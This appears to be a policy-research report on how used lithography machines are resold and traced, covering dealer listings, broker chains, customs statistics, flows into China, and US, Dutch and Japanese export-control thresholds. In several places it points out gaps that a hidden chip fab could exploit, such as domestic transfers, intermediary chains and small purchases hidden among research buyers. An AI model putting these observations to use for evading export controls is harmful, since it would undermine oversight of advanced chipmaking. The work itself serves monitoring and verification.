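Inspection is probably the first time anyone outside the seller's company reads the serial number off the machine. Nikon's engineers can inspect Nikon machines. Moov offers buyers a remote inspection by photograph, because finding an engineer who can travel to the machine may take weeks or months. A photograph of the type plate is good evidence if it is recent and shows the machine for sale, but photographs are easy to reuse. Macquarie forbids other sellers of similar goods from using its images, which suggests that some have done so.

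An inspector may also have to examine a machine without running it. Infineon offers buyers an on-site inspection of a second ion implanter, but without power. An inspector can't measure overlay or resolution on an unpowered lithography machine, so the report could confirm which machine it was and whether it looked complete, but not how well it worked.

The contract sets out what the seller has to do, which can be very little. Infineon's *CANON* page offers a 1998 FPA-3000EX5 stepper in Dresden "as is, where is". The price excludes disconnection, packing and delivery, and Infineon requires full payment in advance. Infineon's involvement can therefore end when the machine leaves the factory, with the buyer's contractors producing the documents from then on.

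Brokers complicate the contracts further. Suppose a chipmaker sells a machine to one broker, who sells it to a second, who sells it to a fab. The sale involves three contracts, but the machine may travel only once, straight from the chipmaker to the final buyer. The shipping papers would then omit both brokers, and each contract would name only two of the four companies. The chipmaker might never learn where its machine went. To reconstruct the sale, an investigator would need at least one document from each broker, and both have commercial reasons to keep their suppliers and customers secret.

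De-installation takes planning. For one piece of cleaning equipment, Infineon promised to dismantle it in May 2026 and make it available to the buyer in July. A contractor dismantling a lithography machine would normally record what it removed and packed, since a missing module could be expensive for the buyer. Infineon's questionnaire distinguishes professional crating "with protocol" from partial and simple crating, so some machines evidently leave without a proper record.

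A machine may then spend months or years in storage. Zhou told Lin that idle equipment often ends up in warehouses because fabs need the floor space and have no process for reselling it. A crated machine is hard to trace because it generates few records besides the warehouse's invoices. Nikon Precision's *Eliminating the Risk of Used Equipment* (2009) warned that buyers in a third-party sale could not be sure whether the machine had been dismantled properly, how it had travelled, or whether anyone had maintained it in the warehouse. Nikon sold an alternative, so it had reason to make these risks sound alarming. But Moov, which benefits from third-party sales, also reports that chipmakers large and small have received used equipment broken, incomplete or months late.

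When a machine is shipped, customs authorities become the first public bodies involved in the sale. Customs declarations record a category of goods, a quantity, a value and the parties to the shipment. They seldom need a serial number unless a licence or a local rule requires one. The named recipient may be a freight agent or a dealer's warehouse. Carriers record crates and weights, but these can be wrong if someone copied them from a bad listing. Infineon's *CANON FPA 3000 I4 (510-x87)* gives a stepper's width as 1,900 cm, its depth as 2,600 cm and its height as 2,450 cm, or 24.5 metres. Somebody entered millimetres as centimetres; the similar stepper in Dresden is 190 cm wide.

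Moov fits tracking devices to shipments so that buyers can follow their position and condition in transit. This is the closest thing in the ordinary trade to the continuous custody record that a treaty would need. However, the record runs only from loading to delivery, and Moov and its customers keep the data. Because the tracker is attached to the shipment, it also would not detect a swap of machines before the crates were closed.

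Refurbishment can break the link between a machine and its records. Nikon buys old machines and assembles complete ones from the usable units of many. If a rebuilt machine has the frame of one, the lens of another and the wafer stage of a third, the refurbisher has to decide which serial number it carries, and only the work order will explain the choice. A treaty would need a rule for this, such as requiring the machine to keep the frame's serial number. An original maker would probably keep its work orders for as long as it supports the machine, but an independent workshop that closes down may leave none.

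The original maker often becomes involved again at installation, because the machine needs software as well as engineers. Nikon includes software licences with its certified machines, and Canon renews the licence when it refurbishes a machine for its owner. A licence transfer gives the maker the new owner's name, even after a chain of brokers. But licence transfers aren't a reliable check, because a buyer with something to hide could run the old software and hire independent engineers. Some sellers also offer equipment without software, as Infineon does for a machine that deposits films.

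The sale formally ends with acceptance. The installer exposes test wafers, compares resolution, overlay and speed with the agreed specification, and asks the buyer to sign. ASML guarantees original specifications and gives a full warranty on the machines it refurbishes, so both sides have a reason to document the result. In an "as is" sale there may be no specification to meet. Installation and acceptance papers, where they exist, are the most useful for tracing because they link a numbered machine to a particular fab at a particular time, while shipping papers may show only that some crates reached a warehouse.

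### What an outsider can learn from a listing

An investigator without access to private papers has to start with the listings. They vary widely even on a single seller's website:

| Listing | Year built | Location | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon, ASML AT1250 | Not given | Not given | One working wafer stage |
| Infineon, Canon FPA-3000EX5 | 1998 | Dresden | Good, no missing parts |
| Infineon, Canon FPA 3000 I4 | 1996 | Regensburg | Poor |
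| Infineon, Canon FPA-3000 i5+ | June 1997 | Villach | Parts replaced 2023–2025 |
| Macquarie, Canon FPA-3000 i5++ | 1998 | Austin | Not given |
| Moov, ASML PAS 5500/300C | "Unknown" | Not given | Operation "unknown" |
| CAE Online, ASML PAS 5500/100D | 1995 | Not given | Not given |

The AT1250 is the most capable machine in the table, but its entry is one of the least detailed. Judging by its name, it is a dry 193 nm TWINSCAN. The catalogue entry has no serial number, build year or address. Infineon, the seller, describes the machine as in good shape for its age, except that only one of its two wafer stages works, so a buyer would have to repair it, run it slowly or take it apart. Until someone repairs the stage, the fault could help identify the machine. If a dealer advertised an AT1250 with the same fault a few months later, it would probably be this one.

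Infineon's *CAI519 Canon FPA 3000 i5+* shows how much detail a willing seller can provide. It lists the machine's month of manufacture, its optional equipment, and the parts replaced between 2023 and 2025, including the stage laser and a shutter in the illumination system. Few machines would share that combination, so the list could help identify this one even without a serial number. However, this more detailed listing is for an i-line stepper, which is of no interest to a hidden AI-chip fab.

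Moov's pages look more uniform, but their fields are often empty. Its entry for an *ASML PAS 5500/300C* carries a "Verified" badge, yet lists the machine's age and operational status as "unknown", has no documents or photographs, and was last verified more than 60 days earlier. Zhou has described verification as a way to spare buyers inaccurate or old listings, but Moov evidently could give this entry the badge without knowing the machine's age or whether it worked. Moov also offers a Nikon NSR-S207D, a 248 nm scanner, as refurbished while giving its operational status as unknown. That entry lists every wafer size from 100 to 300 mm, so a buyer can't tell which size the machine takes now.

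Some descriptions are physically impossible. CAE Online's *Used ASML PAS 5500 #9196425 for sale* gives the machine a resolution of 4 nm, twice as fine as ASML's best EUV machine, and a scanning area of 463 by 513 mm, larger than any wafer it could hold. The finest PAS 5500 uses 193 nm light in air. Even with an aperture of 1, the most that air allows, a 4 nm feature would need

$$k_1 = \frac{4 \times 1}{193} \approx 0.02$$

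when the physical minimum is 0.25. CAE Online's *Used NIKON NSR #293601737 for sale* goes further and claims 0.5 nm, roughly the width of two silicon atoms. CAE Online's *Used CANON FPA 5000 ES #9200127 for sale* errs the other way, with a resolution of 5 micrometres that somehow prints features of 0.25 micrometres.

These passages read like filler, but some of CAE's pages also include real data. CAE Online's *Used ASML PAS 5500 / 100D #9203101 for sale* begins with a configuration list: built in 1995, 365 nm light from a 1,500-watt lamp, 400 nm resolution, 70 nm overlay, 72 wafers an hour. With the listed aperture of 0.6, that gives a k₁ of 0.66, ordinary for a machine of that age. The paragraph below the list instead mentions laser light and a resolution of 300 nm. A program that searched such pages for anything finer than 38 nm would flag worthless steppers from the 1990s and might miss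 an immersion scanner with no resolution on its page. Searching for model names and ignoring the prose would work better.

Even a careful listing usually lacks an identifier that outsiders can use to trace the machine from one seller to another. Macquarie's stepper is asset 226081, Moov's PAS 5500 is product 126873, and CAE's is 9203101. Each number belongs to one company's database, and none is the maker's serial number, so Macquarie's asset number would not help anyone recognise its stepper if it were later listed on Moov. The two kinds of number could easily be confused. In Infineon's catalogue, the entry for the second ion implanter is headed "#941" but gives the serial number as 908.

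A listing can also vanish because the owner has sold the machine, withdrawn it or put it back into service. CAE marks its two PAS 5500s as sold but gives no buyer, destination or date. Someone who saved copies of the main sites every week could narrow down the date and notice sudden demand for one model, but would still have to get the buyer's name from the seller. Saving these copies would be worthwhile for immersion scanners.

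### What the MIT study found

Namdar and Saénz made the most systematic study of these listings. They interviewed seven senior executives and collected entries from nine websites, including those of Infineon, Moov and EquipNet, a firm that handles surplus for large companies. The listings covered January 2010 to March 2024, and the search used several names for each type of equipment. It produced 7,927 entries, of which only 177 were for lithography.

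Most of the lithography sample comes from one broker, CSI SEMI, which supplied 135 of the 177 entries. EquipNet supplied another 25. Moov supplied two, although in June 2026 it was advertising nine immersion scanners of a single model. Namdar and Saénz do not describe any check for the same machine appearing on several sites. The sample therefore reflects one broker's advertising more than the number of machines for sale, and lithography's 2% share of listings does not indicate its share of the trade by value.

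The study's most useful finding for tracing is that only 36 of the 177 entries gave a location. About 25 of those were categorized as East Asia/Pacific. Since South Korea and Singapore have their own categories, many of these entries apparently named only a region. On that evidence, an inspector could identify the country of fewer than one in five advertised lithography machines.

The study draws on a 2020 paper by Hickey and Kozlovski and attributes the gaps to how the trade works. Many traders prefer secrecy, which hides prices and leaves buyers dependent on brokers. Makers give several product numbers to identical items, and descriptions change as equipment moves from seller to seller. Sellers and brokers pass on little about how a machine performs, how it has been modified, or who maintained and repaired it. Chipmakers also worry that competitors could learn trade secrets from the equipment,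 which gives them a reason to remove software and settings before a sale. The listings described above show most of these habits, though Infineon's better entries are exceptions.

The seven interviews are weaker evidence. The executives said that used machines go mainly to universities, start-ups and research departments, and that large companies rarely buy them for production. That is hard to reconcile with ASML's resale of hundreds of machines, many to makers of sensor and radio chips, or with Moov's survey, in which more than 40% of respondents expected to spend more on used equipment. Executives at big chipmakers may have been describing their own companies' habits, and Moov may have known of its respondents because they already bought used machines. If research buyers are common, a government could hide small purchases among theirs, for example by buying two or three immersion scanners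 a year apart in the names of different institutes.

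## Measuring the flow of used machines into China

There appears to be no public count of the used lithography machines that enter China, although China buys more chipmaking equipment from the big manufacturers than any other country and much of the reporting on second-hand machines is about Chinese buyers. The evidence is mostly dealers' remarks to journalists, some interviews for the Japanese government, and trade statistics that don't separate used machines from new ones. Sales of new machines are much better documented and give a sense of scale.

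### New sales for comparison

Chinese buyers spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from five equipment makers, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP. That was 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of the five companies' worldwide revenue. ASML is the only one of the five that makes lithography machines, and the total excludes Nikon and Canon.

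Worldwide sales of used chipmaking equipment are usually estimated at $5 billion to $10 billion a year. Even if Chinese companies had bought all the used equipment sold that year, they would have spent at most about a quarter of what they paid the five makers. The difference is larger for lithography. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that China bought €8.92 billion ($10.45 billion) of equipment from ASML that year. Worldwide sales of used lithography machines, roughly estimated at $400 million to $800 million, equal 4 to 8% of that.

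The committee also obtained China's share of the machines ASML sold, counted in units:

| Type of ASML machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The American Enterprise Institute estimated that Chinese buyers took about 90 of the 129 immersion scanners that ASML shipped in 2024. It put ASML's total DUV shipments that year at 374, which leaves 245 dry machines. China's 64% share of those would be about 157, bringing its total to about 247 machines.

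ASML sold 380 new machines and 38 used ones in 2024, or 418 in all. The committee's percentages probably include ASML's own used sales, because 247 is 59% of 418 but 65% of the 380 new machines alone. If the used machines went to China in the same proportion as ASML's other DUV machines, about 25 of the 38 went there, though this is a guess. Most of the 25 would probably be PAS 5500s.

Other sellers could add to this, but probably not enough to match new sales. Even if China bought all of the 43 to 87 immersion scanners that might be resold worldwide each year, that would be fewer than the roughly 90 it bought from ASML in 2024. But a small hidden fab would need only two to four scanners, so a flow too small to show up in these totals could still matter.

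### Japan

The most quoted figure on the used trade comes from a Nikkei report of February 2021, which other outlets retold. Jeong's *Used Semiconductor Equipment Prices Soar 20% in One Year* gave Nikkei's main finding, that the average price of used chipmaking equipment in Japan had risen by a fifth in a year. TechSpot's *China turns to Japan for semiconductor equipment, avoiding US restrictions* added that lithography prices had tripled, and quoted a source at the leasing company Mitsubishi UFJ Lease & Finance as saying that "nearly 90% of used machines appear to be headed to China".

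The 90% figure is an impression from one person at one company. The source may have meant 90% of the machines the company handled or of all those sold in Japan, by number or by value. The remark was about chipmaking equipment in general. The figure also appears in *China begins buying up used chipmaking machines as US sanctions bite*, along with a dealer's comment that machines worth almost nothing a few years earlier were selling for 100 million yen, then a little under $1 million. All three articles rely on the same Nikkei report, so they don't corroborate one another.

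A year later, Nikkei Asia's *Red-hot Chinese chip investment fuels boom in used equipment* reported that used lithography prices had doubled in two years. That seems inconsistent with a tripling by early 2021, unless prices had since fallen or the dealers were describing different machines. New equipment took 12 to 18 months to arrive, while used equipment was available in about a month. Leasing firms and brokers were buying machines that advanced chipmakers no longer used and reselling them to makers of commodity chips. Some buyers were taking entire production lines for power chips.

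The shortage was worst for 200 mm equipment, much of it more than 20 years old, so most of this boom had little to do with advanced chips. Prices are also a poor guide to how many machines moved. Chips were in short supply worldwide at the time, and the price of a used stepper could have doubled because few were for sale, even if no more were going to China.

In 2023, as Japan prepared to tighten its export controls, dealers in Shenzhen and Ningbo told the South China Morning Post that enquiries had increased (*Chinese factories fret over potential Japanese chip equipment ban*). The Ningbo dealer resold older Nikon and Canon equipment. This is one of the few reports that name a lithography maker, but an increase in enquiries does not show that sales increased.

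The most careful Japanese evidence is Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting's *従来型半導体のサプライチェーン強靭化に向けた製造装置市場等の調査* (2024). A regional office of Japan's economy ministry commissioned the study, which covers equipment for making older types of chip and draws on interviews with eight chipmakers, seven equipment makers and eight traders or maintenance firms. Interviewees said Chinese companies were buying complete sets of equipment at prices far above what the trade had considered reasonable, and that Japanese chipmakers were struggling to find used machines as a result.

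Most of the Japanese chipmakers accepted that their old equipment might go abroad, though a few had rules to keep it out of China. Some sellers refused to sell if they could not learn where a machine was going, and some asked the buyer for a written commitment. At least one interviewee thought these precautions could not stop machines reaching China, because a buyer could always purchase through another company.

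Some interviewees in the study also believed that some Chinese buyers had no plans to run the machines and bought them only to qualify for subsidies or copy the parts. If so, a count of imports would overstate how much production capacity China was gaining. But the interviewees included companies that Chinese bidders had been pricing out of the market, so they were not neutral.

One equipment maker said it had stopped refurbishing because too few used machines were available and their quality was poor. Such a shortage would help explain why Nikon's refurbished sales have fallen since 2023, although Nikon may have had other reasons.

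### South Korea

Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big Korean memory makers, used to sell their old equipment through brokers. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Mulls to Offload Outdated NAND Equipment in China* (2024) reports that China was "rumored" to be a major buyer. Even Samsung may not know what share of its machines ended up there.

In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that both companies had been storing used machines since 2022 instead of selling them. Its sources were three traders of second-hand equipment, according to Mobile World Live. The companies feared trouble with the US government if the machines reached China, and one source said some Chinese buyers had been reselling equipment to Russia.

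Accounts of the report differ on which sales stopped. Asia Economy's *Samsung and SK Hynix Halt Sales of Used Semiconductor Equipment... US Awareness* described a halt to sales worldwide, while Park's *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China* described a halt to sales to Chinese buyers. If the two companies stopped all sales, a dealer offering a former Samsung scanner in 2023 must have bought it before the halt. If they stopped selling only to China, the scanner could have left Korea more recently through a dealer in another country. Samsung told Park that it followed US export rules but neither confirmed nor denied the halt. SK Hynix declined to comment.

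Korean customs figures are inconclusive about the halt. South Korea's exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell by half in the first six months of 2022, compared with a year earlier, according to ETNews' *KRW 907.1 billion sales in the first half… drop in scale*. But the US rules that reportedly prompted the halt came later, in October 2022, and Korea also exports a lot of new equipment made by its own companies.

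Dealers could still resell machines that had already left Samsung and SK Hynix. The Japanese interviewees described a cluster of Korean dealers whose main customers were in Japan and China, and said some had enough money to buy machines in large numbers. A dealer's stock from before 2022 might have lasted for years.

### Taiwan and the West

There is even less evidence about other exporters. Bloomberg's analysis of trade data found that Chinese companies bought nearly $32 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2020 from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and elsewhere. That total includes both new and used equipment, and the published summary doesn't give Taiwan's share. The Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting study mentions that Taiwan has dealers in used parts, but TSMC's surplus machines have received far less press attention than Samsung's.

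For Europe and the United States, the evidence is mainly sellers' own listings, such as Infineon's steppers in Germany and Macquarie's in Texas. These show that Western surplus is for sale, but not who buys it. In *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, Potkin reports that two people told Reuters that international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment and that chains of intermediaries sometimes hide the final buyer. They were describing how a Chinese government project obtained parts, and gave no number of machines.

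| Source country | Period | Evidence | Equipment covered | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2020–21 | "Nearly 90%" of used machines go to China | All types | One person's impression |
| Japan | 2020–22 | Used prices double or triple | Lithography | Dealers' estimates |
| Japan | To March 2024 | Chinese firms buy complete sets | All types, mostly older | 23 interviews |
| South Korea | Early 2022 | Exports to China halve | All types, new and used | Customs total |
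| South Korea | 2022–24 | Samsung and SK Hynix stop selling | All types | Three traders |
| Taiwan | 2020 | An unstated part of $32 billion | All types, new and used | Customs total |
| Europe and US | To 2025 | Surplus listings and bank auctions | All types | Listings, two anonymous sources |

The table's only evidence specific to lithography is about prices, and its two customs totals include new equipment, so it has no count of used lithography machines. It is reasonable to conclude that China was a leading buyer of used equipment from Japan in the early 2020s, since so many separate people in the trade said so, but there is no basis here for estimating how many scanners that included.

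### The shortage of 2026

By the summer of 2026, used machines had become scarce for a different reason. Spending on AI data centres had led chipmakers to expand everywhere at once, and new equipment was taking more than a year to arrive, according to *“신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회* (김, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times. ASML and the other big makers were adding capacity, but factories and cleanrooms take time to build. They were also short of some of the chips for their own machines, because suppliers were serving AI customers first.

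Chinese chipmakers had been using second-hand machines to make up for limits on foreign supply, but Kim reported that this source was shrinking too. Samsung and SK Hynix were increasingly keeping machines they would once have sold and using them for older types of chip or for advanced packaging, the step that joins finished chips together. India and Vietnam were building fabs and wanted the remaining machines.

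Like the earlier reports, the article covers all chipmaking equipment rather than lithography alone, and it gives no number of machines sold or withheld. It mainly argues that the shortage will help Chinese equipment makers win customers at home. But it also describes a change from the 2024 account. Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly holding machines back then because they feared the US government, so clearer rules would have given them a reason to sell again. Now they need the machines for their own production lines, so clearer rules would make less difference.

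The shortage makes some machines easier to trace and others harder. A scanner that stays with its first owner needs only an occasional check, although outsiders would see no sale if the company moved it between its own plants. For machines that do reach the market, higher prices give brokers more reason to sell quickly and ask few questions. Dealers can also more plausibly claim that a machine is going to one of the new fabs in India or Vietnam, so inspectors would have to check that it had arrived.

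### Resale inside China

Years of heavy buying have left China with a large stock of machines that can be resold domestically. The American Enterprise Institute puts China's immersion DUV fleet at several hundred. If the fleet has 300 machines and each is resold every 15 to 30 years, there would eventually be 10 to 20 sales a year. There are probably fewer now, because so many of the machines are new. According to the Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

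Reuters reviewed listings on Alibaba Auction, an online platform, and found that auctions in China had sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. Reuters doesn't say how many lots there were, which models they included, or who bought them, and "equipment" could mean modules as well as complete machines. The report shows that a domestic auction market exists, but not whether anything as capable as an immersion scanner has been sold there.

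A sale of this kind does not cross a border, so it creates no customs record. The auction platform and the two companies will have records, but foreign investigators cannot easily see them. The listing may be the only public trace, so Chinese auction pages are worth saving too.

Foreign chipmakers with plants in China can also sell used machines there. In November 2024 TrendForce, citing the Chosun Daily, reported that Samsung was preparing to sell old equipment from several production lines, including some at its memory plant in Xi'an, to Chinese companies or through third parties. The plant was moving from memory chips with about 100 layers of cells to chips with about 200, which made some of its machines redundant. The report describes only a plan to sell and doesn't mention lithography. But if Samsung sold a scanner from Xi'an, the only customs record of its entering China would date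 from when Samsung imported it, probably as a new machine for its own use.

Other transfers may never be advertised. The select committee found that one subsidiary of Shenzhen's state asset agency owned three chipmakers, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Pengxinwei. SMIC likewise buys through several legal entities. A scanner could move between such companies in an internal reorganisation, with no broker and perhaps no price. State-owned enterprises accounted for 69% of the five big toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, so a lot of equipment could move this way.

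*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, says that Chinese companies under US restrictions can obtain machines, sometimes illegally, from companies that are free to buy them. It gives no example of such a transfer, perhaps because few have happened or because outsiders are unlikely to see them.

ASML may be better able than any foreign government to track used machines in China. It services machines in China and has a repair centre there, so its engineers could notice if a scanner had moved to another fab. But they would find out only if the new owner asked ASML for help, which the operator of a hidden fab would have good reason to avoid.

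### What customs statistics can measure

Customs statistics are the obvious source of data on machines that cross a border. Most countries classify goods under the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes. Heading 8486 covers chipmaking equipment, and subheading 8486.20 covers machines for making chips and similar devices. The subheading groups lithography scanners with machines that etch wafers or coat them with film. Countries can add their own digits to the codes, and China has one code for step-and-repeat lithography machines and another for other equipment that projects or draws circuit patterns on wafers.

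None of these codes separates used machines from new ones. An individual declaration may identify a machine as used, but the published totals combine used and new machines. The Chinese codes also don't distinguish immersion scanners from i-line machines.

The choice of codes can change the result a lot. Bloomberg's figure for 2020 was nearly $32 billion. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put China's imports of semiconductor equipment at $13.8 billion for the first eight months of 2023, the Taipei Times reported. At that rate, the full-year total would be about $21 billion, a third less than in 2020. Yet imports from the Netherlands had nearly doubled from the previous year, to $3.2 billion, as Chinese companies stocked up before new controls. The totals probably differ because the two analyses counted different goods, not because Chinese purchases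 had collapsed.

A country's recorded exports to China may also not match China's recorded imports from that country, because exporters usually record where a shipment is going, while importers usually record where the goods were made. Suppose a Korean chipmaker sells an old ASML scanner to a Chinese fab. South Korea records an export to China, but China records an import of Dutch origin. An investigator would think a machine had gone missing, though both declarations were honest. If the scanner went through a dealer's warehouse in Singapore, the Korean record might not include China at all.

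This difference could be useful, because it means that China's figure for Dutch machines should include used ones from everywhere else. In principle,

$$\text{Chinese imports of Dutch origin} - \text{Dutch exports to China} \approx \text{arrivals from other countries}$$

The two figures must cover the same year and the same codes. The public totals quoted here can't be compared this way because the $3.2 billion covers eight months of 2023 and ASML's $10.45 billion is company revenue for 2024. But ASML's figure is enough to show how precise the comparison would have to be.

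If ten used dry scanners reached China from other countries in 2024, at an assumed $5 million each, they would add $50 million to the gap, or about 0.5% of ASML's sales. Import values normally include freight and insurance, and export values normally don't. If those costs came to 1%, they would add about $105 million, twice as much as the ten scanners. Timing also causes errors. The American Enterprise Institute's estimate that 90 immersion scanners cost $5 billion to $7 billion implies a price of $55 million to $80 million each. One new scanner that left Rotterdam in December and arrived in January could therefore change the gap by more than all ten used ones would.

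Counting machines would work better than adding up their value. If Chinese customs recorded the number of lithography machines arriving in a year, an investigator could subtract the number that ASML, Nikon and Canon said they had delivered. The rest would mostly be machines resold by others. For 2024, the investigator would subtract about 247 machines for ASML. Late arrivals and machines shipped in several consignments would still cause errors of a few units, and a small hidden fab would need only that many immersion scanners.

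Exports from countries with no major lithography maker, such as South Korea, would give the clearest evidence. A complete scanner shipped from Korea to China is almost certainly second-hand, whatever its customs code, unless it is a new one in transit. The average price would roughly indicate the type of machine, since an old i-line stepper might cost $1 million and an immersion scanner many times that. This method works only if the exporting country has a customs code for lithography alone, and an exporter could hide a shipment by declaring it as something else.

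Governments could improve the figures cheaply by adding a customs code for used lithography machines. The European Union already separates used cars from new ones in its tariff. With this code, China's trading partners could at least publish how many used machines their companies had declared for export to China each year. Machines sold at auction within China would still not be counted.

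## Checking a resale against export controls

Most used lithography machines can legally cross a border without government approval. When a seller does need an export licence, the application has to name the machine, the seller and the intended user together, and a public authority keeps it. Few other documents in the used trade do that, so anyone tracing a machine needs to know which resales require a licence. This depends on how finely the machine prints, which country it is leaving and, in some cases, who is buying it.

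### How the thresholds treat a used machine

Most exporting countries start from the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 governments that coordinate controls on goods with both civil and military uses. The EU, Japan and South Korea all base their own lists on it. For lithography machines using light of 193 nm or longer, the traditional limit is a feature size of 45 nm. Exporters calculate this size with a fixed version of the Rayleigh criterion:

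$$\text{feature size for the list} = 0.35 \times \frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{numerical aperture}}$$

The control list's formula gives a resolution of 50 nm for the best immersion machines, which have a numerical aperture of 1.35. They are therefore outside the resolution limit, although they print 38 nm features in practice. EUV machines are controlled because the list covers any wavelength shorter than 193 nm.

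The Netherlands and the United States responded by replacing 0.35 with 0.25. The formula then gives 36 nm for the same immersion machine, and any machine with an aperture above about 1.07 meets the 45 nm test. Both countries also added a test based on single-machine overlay. The Netherlands has required a licence for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less since September 2023, and for those up to 2.4 nm since September 2024. The US regulations use the same two limits and put immersion machines with looser overlay in a separate category with lighter controls.

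| Machine | Feature size at 0.35 | Feature size at 0.25 | Single-machine overlay | Dutch immersion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best dry 193 nm (aperture 0.93) | 73 nm | 52 nm | – | Not covered |
| XT:1950Hi | 50 nm | 36 nm | 4 nm | Not covered |
| NXT:1980Di | 50 nm | 36 nm | 1.6 nm | Covered since 2024 |
| NXT:2100i | 50 nm | 36 nm | 0.9 nm | Covered since 2023 |

ASML's product page lists the NXT:1980Di's overlay as 1.6 nm, but its launch announcement gave 1.2 nm. Under the launch figure, the machine would have needed a Dutch licence a year earlier. According to the American Enterprise Institute, Chinese companies had two years to stockpile equipment between the American controls of 2022 and the wider Dutch controls of September 2024. Many of the machines they bought in that period will eventually come up for resale.

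A machine's age does not affect whether it is controlled. The EU's list covers "both new and used goods", and the American and Dutch limits depend on what a machine can do, not when ASML built it. Refurbishment matters only if it changes performance. A workshop that restores a worn machine to its original overlay, or improves on it, could bring the machine back under the controls.

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in July 2023, including advanced immersion machines. A seller of a used Nikon scanner in Japan has to check it against that list, regardless of how a similar ASML model is classified under Dutch rules. South Korea has no lithography maker and does not appear to have an equivalent of the Dutch immersion rule. The American thresholds have changed little since these rules appeared. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*,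 Washington has not substantively updated its controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024.

### Which country's law follows the machine

An export licence normally comes from the country the machine is leaving, regardless of where the maker built it. An exporter in Germany applies to the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA). Sellers in Japan and South Korea apply to their trade ministries.

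A Dutch licence covers a machine's export from the Netherlands but not its next transfer. The Dutch government can require the first buyer to sign an end-use statement promising not to pass the machine on without permission. But the statement binds only the company that signed it, and the government may never hear of a breach. Machines exported before the controls began may have no such statement.

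American law is different because it can continue to apply to goods as they change owners. It covers re-export (shipping a controlled item from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfer (a change of user or use within one foreign country). The person making the re-export or transfer is responsible for applying to the US Commerce Department, even if they have never been to the United States.

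It is hard to determine whether US law covers a Dutch or Japanese machine. The whole machine comes under US export controls if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value, usually 25% for shipments to China. It may also be covered by the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. The American Enterprise Institute says the rule could apply to ASML's machines partly because Cymer, a California company that ASML owns, makes light sources for them.

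In December 2024 the US applied a version of this rule to advanced chipmaking equipment, but exempted shipments from about 30 countries that have, or could be expected to adopt, similar controls. The Netherlands, Japan and Germany are exempt, but South Korea is not. So the same used scanner could need an American licence if shipped to China from Busan but not from Hamburg.

Export controls on a resale can also depend on the buyer. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies and institutions that need a licence to receive goods covered by US rules. For some Chinese chip companies on the list, the foreign direct product rule also covers less advanced equipment. A seller therefore has to check both the machine and the buyer, which is difficult when the buyer is a broker buying for stock.

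US rules also forbid anyone to buy, store, finance or service a covered item while knowing that somebody exported it illegally. An illegal export can therefore cause legal problems for every later owner who knows about it. This gives careful leasing companies a good reason to ask about a machine's history, but it can discourage less careful dealers from asking.

### Three resales

Suppose a chipmaker in Dresden sells a dry 193 nm scanner to a Chinese maker of sensor chips. With an aperture of 0.93, the machine is not controlled under the EU limit and would not be under the stricter Dutch formula either. The seller normally needs no licence, and it can ask BAFA to confirm this in writing. It must tell BAFA if it knows that the machine is intended for a prohibited weapons programme or for certain military uses. In the export declaration, the seller states to German customs that the machine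 is not on the dual-use list, and customs officers would seldom have the expertise to check this.

In the second sale, a Korean memory maker sells an XT:1950Hi immersion machine through a dealer to a company in China. The traditional formula gives the machine a resolution of 50 nm, which puts it outside the usual list, so the dealer would probably need a Korean licence only if it had reason to suspect a weapons use. Under US law, the machine's 4 nm overlay keeps it out of the advanced category, so a sale to an ordinary Chinese company would probably need no American licence. The dealer would have to apply for one if the buyer were one of the Chinese chip companies subject to the wider rule. An NXT:1980Di sold from Korea could need an American licence whoever the buyer was.

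In the third case, a Chinese chipmaker sells an NXT:1980Di to another company in the same province. The machine stays in China, so the Dutch export rules do not apply. If ASML delivered it before September 2024, the original export may not have needed a Dutch licence either. American law could cover the sale as an in-country transfer, particularly if the buyer is on the Entity List. But the two companies have little reason to apply for an American licence, and American officials would struggle to detect the sale.

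Chinese customs may have to know about a resale. Chipmakers in China can import much of their equipment duty-free, but customs officials then supervise it for three years, and the owner needs their permission to sell it during that period. The requirement ends well before most chipmakers would want to sell a scanner. A government that was hiding a fab could also keep its customs records secret.

| Resale to a Chinese buyer | Export licence | Authorities that would learn of it |
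|---|---|---|
| Dry 193 nm machine from Germany | Normally none | German and Chinese customs |
| XT:1950Hi from South Korea | Normally none from Korea; American for some buyers | Korean and Chinese customs; US Commerce Department if the buyer requires it |
| NXT:1980Di within China | None from the Netherlands; possibly American | Chinese customs, if imported duty-free within three years |

In the first two cases, customs authorities at least learn that a machine has crossed the border. In the third, an undeclared fab could acquire an immersion scanner without any foreign authority receiving a document. That scanner is also the best suited of the three machines to making advanced chips.

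### Where the controls leave gaps

The thresholds in export controls mainly cover the newest immersion machines and leave out older immersion scanners and dry machines, both of which a hidden fab could use.

The American and Dutch rules already set limits on resolution and overlay, so the American Enterprise Institute's proposal for controls based on measurable properties would mainly set wider limits and rely less on what buyers say. Regulators would also not have to prove what a buyer intended, which would help with used machines because their buyers change over time.

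Most of the institute's evidence nevertheless concerns new ASML machines that Chinese companies upgraded or used for finer work than their sellers had declared. The institute usually uses "refurbishment" to mean this kind of change by the buyer rather than restoration before a resale. One of its examples is a machine designed for 28 nm chips that SMIC was testing for 7 nm production. The report's link suggests that this was a scanner built in China. If so, controls on exporting complete machines would not have stopped SMIC from getting it.

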